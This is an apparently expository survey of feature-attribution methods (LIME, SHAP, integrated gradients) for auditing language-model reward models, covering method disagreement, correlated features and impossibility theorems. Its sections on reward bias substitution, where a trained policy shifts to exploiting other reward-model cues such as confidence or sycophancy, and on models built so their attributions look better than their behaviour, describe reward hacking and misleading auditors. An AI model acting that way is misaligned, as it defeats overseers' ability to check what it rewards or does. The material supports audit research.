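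High feature agreement on COMPAS means little, because two random orderings of its seven features would share 71% of their top five on average. For text, Krishna and colleagues overstate the disagreement when they interpret a rank agreement below 0.1 as disagreement on more than 90% of the top words. If two lists are identical except that one has an extra word at the top, every other word moves down a place and rank agreement falls to zero. Feature agreement on the news sentences reached 0.61 for the plain gradient and gradient × input, compared with about 0.25 expected for random lists.

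Rank correlation can also exaggerate disagreement. In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) invent two attributions for the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Both give nearly all the credit to "great" but rank the six unimportant words in opposite orders. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, is −0.43, while the Pearson correlation of the values is 0.99. Jukić et al. therefore prefer Pearson correlation, but it was also low for many pairs of methods. On DistilBERT, a small language model, it was between 0.20 and 0.27 for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT across four datasets.

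Newer measurements show no better agreement. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) had Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations of each answer. They scored each explanation twice, once with LIME and once with a version of integrated gradients, by whether it depended on the same words of the question as the answer did. Over 10,880 questions, the two methods picked the same best explanation about 20% of the time and overlapped by about 60% in their top three. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree just as often, though Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate. When they trained the models to score better under one method, the gains mostly did not carry over to the other.

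*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports a milder disagreement in credit scoring. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh under SHAP.

### Why correct attributions differ

In the invented example, nobody made a mistake about "perhaps". There are several other correct ways to calculate its attribution, and they don't agree on the sign either:

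| Calculation | Attribution of "perhaps" |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient at three occurrences | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with no "perhaps" | +1.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with two | −0.5 |
| Delete one occurrence | −0.5 |
| Delete all three | +1.5 |
| Straight line through copies with two or three | −0.5 per occurrence |
| Straight line through copies with none to three | +0.5 per occurrence |

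The two rows for integrated gradients differ only in the baseline. The two deletion rows differ in whether they remove one occurrence of the word or all of them. The last two rows use LIME's method and differ in the neighbourhood, which is the range of altered copies the line is fitted to. All the numbers are correct, but they measure different things. An auditor who wants to know whether hedging raised this answer's score at all needs the +1.5. If the worry is that a policy which already hedges three times will hedge even more, the negative gradient is a better guide, and a fourth "perhaps" would indeed lower the score by 1.5 points.

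Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model can have only one ranking of importance for a decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. The table gives a counterexample. Sarpong and Commey argue nearly the opposite, that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share a baseline, neighbourhood and other such choices. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same units, then comparing baselines and the treatment of missing features, and then rerunning both with more samples. Only a difference that remains after these checks should count as a disagreement.

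Their view explains a pattern that Krishna and colleagues found on the tabular data. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. In a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i$, the gradient is $w_i$ everywhere, so averaging it over noisy copies of the input changes nothing and SmoothGrad also gives $w_i$. Gradient × input gives $w_ix_i$, and so do integrated gradients from a baseline of zero. A feature with a large weight and a value of zero therefore ranks near the top for the first pair and last for the second, even though anyone can read the model's weights directly.

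For text, the choice of neighbourhood can greatly change LIME's attributions. *LIME-LLM* (2026) replaces LIME's deletions with fluent rewrites by a language model. On three benchmarks, this improved the match with the words people had marked as important by 34%, 87% and 135%. A better match is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness, but the size of the change indicates how strongly LIME's attributions depend on the altered copies of the text it uses.

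### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each participant saw five pairs, all for the neural network trained on COMPAS. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers had picked, for each pair of methods, the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation. Even so, in 68% of cases participants thought the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

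Participants who saw a disagreement said which explanation they would rely on. They favoured Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input 7%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and nearly a third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, so an auditor who chooses this way may discard the explanation that would have exposed a flaw.

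The paper's most quoted figure, that 86% of responses resolved disagreements by an arbitrary rule or not at all, comes from the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had a personal rule, such as using the best-documented software package, and five had no way to decide. The other two proposed measuring fidelity, though fidelity tests can also contradict each other. The percentage is rough with so few people, but these practitioners clearly had no shared method.

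### Averaging and training for agreement

An obvious remedy is to average the methods. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, mention earlier work that combined attributions in this way and obtained more stable ones. Averaging makes sense if every method estimates the same quantity with some error. Suppose that $m$ methods have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average is then

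$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Averaging six methods removes 83% of the variance if their errors are independent, but only 42% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. It does not reduce a bias common to all six. Averaging causes a worse problem when the methods estimate different quantities. The average of −1 and +1.5 for "perhaps" is 0.25, which matches neither quantity and makes a word with a substantial effect look unimportant.

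Schwarzschild and colleagues instead train the model so that its explanations agree. They add a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\big[\mu s+(1-\mu)p\big]$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual prediction error, and $s$ and $p$ are the rank correlation and ordinary correlation between the plain gradient and integrated gradients. $\lambda$ sets the weight on agreement, and $\mu$ divides that weight between the two correlations. On housing data with $\lambda=0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96%. It also rose from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the loss does not include. On another dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

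To check whether the methods were merely agreeing on nonsense, the researchers added random columns to the data. LIME ranked these columns among the top five features 11.8% of the time on average without consensus training and 9.1% with it. This suggests that consensus training doesn't push LIME toward uninformative features, but it doesn't test whether the methods divide credit correctly among the informative ones.

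Consensus training also made the networks closer to linear. In a reward model trained this way, the curve for "perhaps" might be closer to a straight line, so the choice of baseline would matter less. That would help an auditor, but the model would predict preferences worse if people do like a little hedging and dislike a lot of it. The experiments used small networks on tables with six or seven features. For language models, Jukić and colleagues tried a penalty that keeps the network's internal representation of each word close to the word's original embedding. On two datasets, the average Kendall's τ for DistilBERT roughly doubled, from 0.18 to 0.36 and from 0.15 to 0.33, which is still low.

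Neither form of training helps an auditor examine a finished reward model, because retraining produces a different model. And once a developer has trained a model so that explanation methods agree, an auditor can't treat that agreement as independent confirmation of the explanations.

### What agreement is worth

*XALIGN* (2026) makes a moderate case for agreement. When different methods converge, it is less likely that the explanation is an artefact of one technique, and where they don't, an analyst should look more closely. This is sound if the methods err independently. Suppose that one word in a 20-word response matters most, and that each of two methods finds it 70% of the time and otherwise picks another word at random. If both pick the same word, the probability that it is the right one is

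$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2/19}\approx 0.99$$

If instead the two methods always make the same mistakes, they always agree, so their agreement leaves the probability at 0.70.

Attribution methods can easily make the same mistakes. On an LSTM, Jukić and colleagues measured a correlation of exactly 1 between DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP on all four datasets, which reflects how similar the two calculations are. Less similar methods may still test the model on the same unnatural inputs. If a reward model deducts points for a broken sentence but its score doesn't otherwise depend on the word "is", LIME, Kernel SHAP and deletion of one word at a time would all credit "is", because deleting it breaks the sentence. The three methods would agree on a false conclusion, which an auditor could expose by scoring one fluent answer without "is". *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*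 (2024) accepts agreement as a proxy for faithfulness but adds that two different methods with similar results are probably "similarly (un)faithful", so both could be right or both could be wrong.

The best evidence for relying on consensus gives an auditor some reason to distrust a method that disagrees with the rest. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two language models, BERT and ModernBERT, on random strings of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so an unbiased method should pick its top word equally often from every position. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others in the positions it picked was also the furthest from this even spread. That method was usually the plain gradient.

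The same data give less reason to trust the majority. For BERT on strings in which each punctuation mark occurred only once, each of the six methods was closer on average to the other methods than to the even spread. On the other two datasets, this was true of every method except integrated gradients. Most of the methods therefore tended to favor the same positions, even though no position carried any information. This pattern may come from BERT itself, in which case the methods captured it correctly, or it may come from the methods, and we can't tell which from their agreement.

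## Correlated features: when length and quality rise together

Two programs can both compute exact Shapley values for the same reward score and get different results. The Shapley formula requires the model's output when some features are missing, and there are two common ways to fill in those features. Both give the same values if the features are independent, but the features of a written response rarely are. For example, a longer answer has room for more correct facts, so length and accuracy tend to rise together. An auditor needs to know which of the two the model rewards.

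Marginal SHAP draws the missing features at random from the whole dataset and ignores the features that are present. Conditional SHAP draws them only from cases that share the present features. If $x_S$ stands for the values of the present features and $X_{\bar S}$ for the missing ones, the two definitions of $v(S)$ are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

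Suppose the accuracy value for a long response is missing. Marginal SHAP fills it in with values from randomly chosen responses, most of them shorter, while conditional SHAP uses values from other responses of the same length.

### A reward model that rewards only length

Suppose the reward depends only on length, so $r=L$, where $L$ is the number of standard deviations a response's length is above or below the mean. Accuracy, $A$, is measured the same way. Both are normally distributed, and their correlation is 0.8. The response to explain is one standard deviation above average in both length and accuracy, so $L=A=1$.

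| Features present | $v$, marginal | $v$, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Length | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. With accuracy present and length missing, marginal SHAP draws lengths from all responses, which average 0. Conditional SHAP draws them from responses with an accuracy of 1, and these have an average length of 0.8. Averaging over the two orders gives, for marginal SHAP,

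$$\phi_L=\tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(1-0)\big]=1,\qquad \phi_A=\tfrac12\big[(0-0)+(1-1)\big]=0$$

and for conditional SHAP

$$\phi_L=\tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(1-0.8)\big]=0.6,\qquad \phi_A=\tfrac12\big[(0.8-0)+(1-1)\big]=0.4$$

An auditor reading the conditional result would see substantial credit for accuracy, but this model would give the same score if every fact in the response were wrong. For an equally long but inaccurate response ($A=-1$), conditional SHAP gives 1.4 to length and −0.4 to accuracy, which looks like a penalty for errors even though the model doesn't penalize them. A model that rewards only accuracy would get 0.4 for length and 0.6 for accuracy on the original response. The charts for the length-only and accuracy-only models already look similar, and both approach an even split as the correlation approaches 1.

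Marginal SHAP therefore gives a Shapley value of exactly zero to any feature that has no effect on the output, while conditional SHAP may not. The weakness of marginal SHAP is that it scores unlikely combinations of features. Among responses with a length of 1, about 9% have below-average accuracy, but marginal SHAP fills in below-average accuracy half the time. This does no harm here because the model ignores accuracy. But if the model had a glitch that added ten points to long answers with almost no correct facts, marginal SHAP would mix some of those points into its explanation of an ordinary long answer, even if no real answer had ever triggered the glitch.

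### The dispute over the right version

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used the marginal version as an approximation. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, try to improve on this approximation. They want $v(S)$ to be the best estimate of the prediction given only the features in $S$, and the conditional expectation is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. By this standard, marginal SHAP can be badly wrong even for a linear model. They also suggest adding up the Shapley values of dependent features and reporting the total. Length and accuracy together get 1 under both versions, which is correct but doesn't help an auditor who needs to tell them apart.

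Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue against such improvements because they think the approximation is the better definition. In their example, two yes-or-no features always have the same value and the model returns the first. Conditional SHAP gives the second feature +¼ or −¼, although changing it never changes the output. They attribute the error to confusing observation with intervention. Observing that a response is accurate gives evidence that it is also long, but setting the accuracy input by hand while leaving the other inputs alone does not. Explaining a model means describing how its output responds when someone sets its inputs, which calls for the marginal version. The argument doesn't depend on how length and accuracy influence each other in the world, because it concerns only how the model's inputs determine its output.

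Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, marginal SHAP reduces to

$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

They trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default on a loan, ranked each applicant's features with both versions of SHAP, and set the features to their averages one at a time in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was inevitable, because the marginal SHAP value $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ is exactly how much the log odds fall when feature $i$ is set to its mean. The experiment therefore illustrates the argument for marginal SHAP but adds little independent support.

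Conditional SHAP does better in their other example. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes, and fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it credited genes that the model had dropped. This is useful to a biologist, who cares about the disease rather than the particular model. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict deaths without giving it body mass index, and conditional SHAP still credited that feature. They suggest that this could expose a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its developers left out, though simple correlations could too.

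Researchers still disagree about whether conditional or marginal SHAP should be the default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular implementation for tree models, use the marginal version by default. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both, since conditional SHAP also requires a model of how the features depend on each other.

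*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, in which setting one feature also changes whatever that feature causes in the world. In the length example, the result depends on why length and accuracy are correlated. If accuracy makes answers longer because correct facts take up space, accuracy again gets 0.4. If length makes answers more accurate, or if both come from the writer's skill, accuracy gets 0. An auditor would have to determine which explanation is right before using this method, even though the model ignores accuracy.

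An auditor wants to know what the reward model rewards, so by Chen and colleagues' distinction the audit should use marginal SHAP. The unlikely feature combinations this method creates are also less of a drawback here than in credit scoring. A policy in training may well write long answers with few correct facts, even if such answers are rare in the preference data, and the auditor should want to know how they score. This argument applies only to responses that a policy could plausibly write, not to the broken sentences that result when the features are single words and a program replaces them independently.

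### Rankings across retrained models

Marginal SHAP identifies length as the cue in this particular model, but another training run could have produced a different model. If length and accuracy predict people's preferences about equally well, one run may lead to a model that depends mostly on length and the next to one that depends mostly on accuracy. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no single ranking of the features can then have all of these properties:

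- Faithful: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features, without ties.

Here, "complete" is unrelated to whether the attributions add up to the output, and "faithful" is defined relative to the attributions, whether or not they reflect what the model computes.

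To prove this, suppose length has the larger attribution in model $f$ and accuracy has the larger one in model $f'$. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say length. Because the ranking is stable, it also puts length first for $f'$. But a ranking faithful to $f'$ must put accuracy first, which is a contradiction. Putting accuracy first instead contradicts faithfulness to $f$ in the same way.

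The only assumption is that training can produce two such models, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. They included the proof in a set of 305 theorems written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The check confirms that the core result needs no other assumption. Because the proof is so short, the theorem's practical importance depends on how often the Rashomon property holds.

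Caraker and colleagues trained 20 tree-based models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of correlated features swapped order in more than 10% of the models. 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. Among datasets with 20 or more features, 93% were, though datasets with more features also have more pairs, and one unstable pair is enough to count.

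In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, so which one ranked higher was almost random. Correlation alone doesn't make the ranking unstable. In a consumer loan dataset, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age mattered about three times as much.

Their remedy is to train 25 or more models and average the attributions. The same method measures the same quantity in every model, so the average describes a feature's importance under the training procedure. If the difference between two features' averages is too small relative to their variation across models, the analyst reports a tie, which makes the ranking more stable but incomplete.

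Averaging 25 models brought the flip rate below 1% on synthetic data, but it was still 29.8% for the two tumour measurements. Caraker and colleagues report 0% for averages of 50 models, but they had only 50 models to draw from, so unless they reused some, they could test only one such average. By their formula, it would take about 120 models to get this pair below 5%.

The theorem concerns global rankings across retrained models, whereas an audit often concerns one finished reward model that a developer is about to use. A fixed model has one set of attributions, and a ranking of its features can be both faithful and complete in the sense of the theorem. (The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, by contrast, concerns what attributions can reveal about a single model.)

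Averaging attributions across retrained models could mislead someone auditing a fixed model. If half of the retrained models reward length and the other half reward accuracy, the average attribution is equal for both features, although the model under audit may reward only length. Differences between retrained models become a problem when someone applies the findings to the next version of the reward model or treats them as facts about the preference data.

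Caraker and colleagues also prove that switching to conditional SHAP does not avoid the theorem if the two features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles. Their experiment on this point used the "interventional" mode of the SHAP software, which computes marginal SHAP, so it doesn't show how conditional SHAP behaves in practice.

### Feature imprint: a regression on labelled responses

Regression offers a more direct way to separate correlated cues in a reward model for language. For *SEAL* (2025), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the responses in Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. There were 19 yes-or-no features, including whether a response was harmless, helpful or eloquent. These describe whole responses, so they can capture a tone that no single word carries. The researchers then fitted the scores of an open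 reward model from OpenAssistant to the labels:

$$r(t)=\alpha_i+\sum_\tau\beta_\tau\,t(\tau)+\varepsilon$$

Here $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha_i$ differs for each preference pair and absorbs anything that depends only on the prompt. With two responses per pair, the regression in effect explains the difference between their scores by the differences between their labels. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is the "feature imprint", the number of points associated with a feature when the other labels stay the same. After training on this dataset, the imprint of harmlessness was 2.09, compared with −0.85 for an earlier version of the reward model, and the imprint of eloquence had fallen from 1.40 to 0.81.

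Because the regression includes all the features at once, it can separate correlated ones. For the reward that equals length, a regression on length and accuracy returns coefficients of 1 and 0, in agreement with marginal SHAP. Revel and colleagues also removed any feature that the others predicted too well. Their criterion was the variance inflation factor,

$$\text{VIF}=\frac{1}{1-R^2}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the feature's variance that the other features explain, and they dropped features with a value above 5. A correlation of 0.8 between two features gives 2.8, so both would stay. A correlation of 0.95 gives 10.3, so one would have to go. If the regression dropped length, accuracy would get a coefficient of 0.95 in a model that ignores accuracy. The same kind of error occurs if length was never on the list, so an imprint is only as trustworthy as the choice of the other features.

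Labelling errors also shift credit between correlated features. Suppose a reward equals eloquence alone, on a continuous scale with a variance of 1, and helpfulness has a correlation of 0.8 with eloquence. If the eloquence ratings contain random error with a variance of 0.36, the regression assigns coefficients of 0.5 to eloquence and 0.4 to helpfulness. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels changed when a different language model did the labelling, so such errors are likely, though their size is hard to estimate.

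They also tested the reward model by changing its inputs. A language model rewrote 1% of the pairs in a different tone, and the share of pairs on which the reward model agreed with the human choice fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive a text sounded had a statistically significant association with new disagreements. Changes in eloquence did not, even though eloquence had an imprint of 0.81. A feature can add points without reversing many preferences, so an auditor can't use its imprint to determine which cues will cause errors.

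### Correcting one cue can shift another

An auditor who correctly finds that a model rewards length might recommend subtracting points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training a small Llama model with a reward model from the Skywork series. They subtracted $\lambda$ = 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ran the training four times at each setting.

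| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that a correction to one bias leads the policy to exploit another. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedges add words, and that answers without hedges sound more confident.

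Their measure of how much a reward depends on each cue does take correlation into account. If $\Phi$ is the list of cues, such as length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), the "linear reliance" of a reward $r$ is

$$g=\big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\,r]$$

These are the coefficients of a joint regression. In the length example they are 1 and 0, whereas the separate correlations with the reward are 1 and 0.8. The formula doesn't work if two cues are exact duplicates, so Lamparth and colleagues assume that none are. They also say that the measure is associational, so it doesn't establish that a cue causes a higher reward.

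Even a correct $g$ would not predict what the policy does after a correction. Suppose that in the reference policy's own responses, length and confidence follow a joint normal distribution, both on a standardised scale. If a developer subtracts $\kappa$ points per unit of length, the formula for the best policy implies that the average confidence changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{\kappa}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}(\text{length},\text{confidence})$$

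where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With $\kappa=0.2$, $\beta=0.1$ and a correlation of −0.5, responses get shorter by two standard deviations and more confident by one. This happens even if the reward model gives no credit for confidence, so an attribution of zero for confidence would be correct and the policy would still become more confident.

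The covariance in this formula is that of the reference policy's responses, but an audit often uses responses from other sources. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from the audit data can distinguish four cases with different outcomes: a clean success, a success that also shifts another bias, a harmful substitution and an overcorrection. The cases have the same audit data, reward model, correction and true reward, and differ only in the reference policy. The result holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the data.

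One published correction adjusts reward scores for length after training. When retested on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length across all responses from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models ended up favouring shorter responses, and for three of them the new correlation was stronger than the original. Because the policy learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, the correlation across all responses overstated how well the correction worked.

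Lamparth and colleagues prove that an auditor can distinguish the four outcomes by comparing the true reward and the other cues in responses from policies trained with the original and the corrected reward. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reports all of this. Twelve show that the trained policy improved but don't report what happened to the other cues. The check also covers only the cues someone chose to measure, and correlations don't reliably indicate which cues will change. In 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. Sycophancy showed no statistically significant change in the training experiment, although this difference in length suggests that a length penalty would increase it.

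## Different behaviour, same attribution: the impossibility theorem and explanations made to mislead

An auditor can exactly compute the SHAP value of length in a finished reward model and still not know whether a longer response would score higher. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for SHAP, integrated gradients and every other method with two common properties. A supplier can therefore build a model whose attributions make its behaviour look better than it is.

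### What the theorem rules out

People often treat attributions as predictions of what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues mention researchers who computed Shapley values for the eligibility rules of clinical trials and took a value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's result. Such readers want to know the model's counterfactual behaviour, meaning how the output changes when one feature moves a little from its present value and the others stay fixed.

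The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. As in the first section, a method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, it gives feature $j$ the attribution it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The plain gradient and LIME are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It doesn't cover conditional SHAP either, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result there.

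The impossibility theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can take a continuous range of values around its present one, and the baseline includes some values outside the small neighbourhood the auditor is asking about. If the baseline is a dataset, one example outside the neighbourhood is enough. Second, for any behaviour near the input, the class of possible models must include models that behave this way there and consist of straight pieces further out. Large enough neural networks with the common ReLU activation satisfy this because they are themselves made of straight pieces.

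Suppose the auditor wants to decide between two hypotheses, for example that the reward rises with length near this response and that it falls. The auditor looks at the attributions $\phi$ and rejects the first hypothesis with probability $h(\phi)$. Specificity is the probability of rightly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rightly rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models to which they apply. The theorem is

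$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

An auditor who decides by coin toss gets 0.5 for both, and one who always rejects gets 0 and 1. Both auditors ignore the model, yet no way of interpreting the attributions guarantees a better trade-off than theirs.

### Building models with the same attribution

The proof is easiest to follow with a single feature. Completeness then determines the attribution entirely:

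$$\phi=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

The slope of $f$ at $x$ does not appear in this formula. Suppose a reward depends only on length, the baseline lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 words, and the response to explain has 500 words and a score of 0. Between 400 and 600 words, the reward rises by one point per 100 words, stays flat or falls by one point per 100 words. Below 400 words it is constant. Above 600 words it changes by $b$ points per 100 words. The average reward is $0.8b$ in all three models, so the attribution of length is $-0.8b$:

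| Reward between 400 and 600 words | $b=0$ | $b=-2.5$ | $b=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Stays flat | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Falls | 0 | 2 | −2 |

An attribution of 2 is therefore compatible with a model that rewards extra words, one that penalizes them and one whose score they don't change. One can give any of the three models any attribution by choosing $b$. For integrated gradients with an empty response as the baseline, the attribution is the score at 500 words minus the score at 0 words, so one would adjust the reward for very short responses instead.

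Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this always works. For any behaviour near the input and any number, some model in the class has both that behaviour and that number as its attribution. Linearity extends the result to models with many features, because length keeps its attribution when one adds functions of the other features. Now take one model for which the first hypothesis is true and one for which the second is true, both with attribution $\phi$. The auditor rejects the first hypothesis with probability $h(\phi)$ in both cases, so

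$$\text{specificity}\le 1-h(\phi),\qquad \text{sensitivity}\le h(\phi)$$

and the two cannot add up to more than 1.

The plain gradient at 500 words is 1, 0 or −1 in the three models, so it distinguishes them. For any model that has a gradient, the gradient gives the right answer for small enough changes to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail however small the change, because they also depend on the reward at lengths far from 500 words. This reverses the usual ranking, which places SHAP and integrated gradients above the plain gradient because they satisfy completeness.

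### How common the failure is

One could object that auditors examine models trained for a purpose, which are unlikely to be worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many pairs like those in the table and that the functions are simple, but this doesn't show that training often produces them. Their other two results are more relevant to the objection.

The first is about averages. Take the models $f(x)=ax^n-x$ with a fixed $n\ge 2$, choose $a$ at random from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at $x=1$. The slope there is $na-1$, which is positive if $a>1/n$. If the baseline has a mean of zero and $m$ is the baseline average of $X^n$, the attribution is

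$$\phi=a(1-m)-1$$

which is positive only if $a>1/(1-m)$. For $a$ between these two thresholds, the attribution has the wrong sign. If $m$ is between ½ and 1, the gap always includes the values from ½ to 2, which have a probability of about 29%. For instance, let $n=2$ and $a=1$, and let the baseline consist of −0.8 and 0.8 in equal shares. The slope is then 1 and the attribution is −0.64.

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time, but their proof sets the baseline mean to zero, a condition they omit when stating the result. With a baseline fixed at 0.8 and $n=2$, $m$ is still 0.64, but the sign is wrong for only about 2% of the models. The result shows that failures can be common even among very simple models, but a quarter is not a general error rate.

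The second result is experimental. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks, with different random seeds, on each of five tabular datasets (on wines, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three collections of small images. They computed attributions for 20 test examples per network. To measure how a network behaved, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, up or down, and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attributions could have predicted two things: whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature.

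SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but in many other cases they were no better than guessing. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simple enough for the slope at one point to predict the effect of larger changes.

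SHAP was never meant to answer these local questions, since it compares an input with a whole population, but many users take a positive SHAP value to mean that more of the feature would raise the output. The results were similar for changes of 1% to 50% of a feature's range, so they don't depend on the changes being tiny. The image results matter less for audits of text, because each feature was a single pixel. LIME's success may not carry over to text either, because in these experiments it added a little random noise to numbers, whereas for text it deletes whole words.

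Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an auditor must already know about a model for an explanation to add anything. Before seeing the explanation, the auditor knows the model's output for one input, which many functions could produce. The explanation rules out some of these functions. Günther and colleagues call it informative if the remaining functions, as a group, are less able to fit random labels than the original set (that is, they have lower Rademacher complexity).

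By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the auditor knows only that the model is differentiable, since a tiny wiggle in the model's function at the input can produce any gradient there. For example, the gradient of 1 at 500 words is correct, but the auditor can't tell from it whether the slope holds for the next hundred words or only for the next two. Gradients become informative if the slope and its rate of change have known limits. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth.

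Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how smooth or simple their model is, or certify that an explanation stays nearly the same within a stated distance of the input. They consider current explanations meaningless without such assurances. This seems too strong, because their definition treats every function in the class as equally possible, while an auditor may have good reasons to expect a fairly smooth reward model. But the attribution provides no evidence for this assumption.

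### When the features are words

The theorem assumes continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof also works for discrete features with more than a few values, which would include a count of words or apologies. The theorem's construction fails for a feature that records only whether a word is present, because that feature has two values and none further out to adjust. If a reward is a sum of points for such words, and the baseline is a text without them, the Shapley value of a word is exactly the change in score when someone deletes it.

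The problem comes back as soon as words or properties interact. Here are two invented reward models for a response that may contain an apology and may be correct:

| Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Apology only | −1 | 3 |
| Correct only | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

Both models give the full response 3 points, and in both the Shapley values are 1 for the apology and 2 for correctness. If someone removes the apology from the full response, Model A's score falls by 3 points and Model B's rises by 1. An auditor with only the score and the attributions could not tell which model would teach a policy to apologize in correct answers. (Integrated gradients for text use embeddings, which are continuous, so there the theorem applies directly. But a small step away from a word's embedding doesn't usually lead to another word.)

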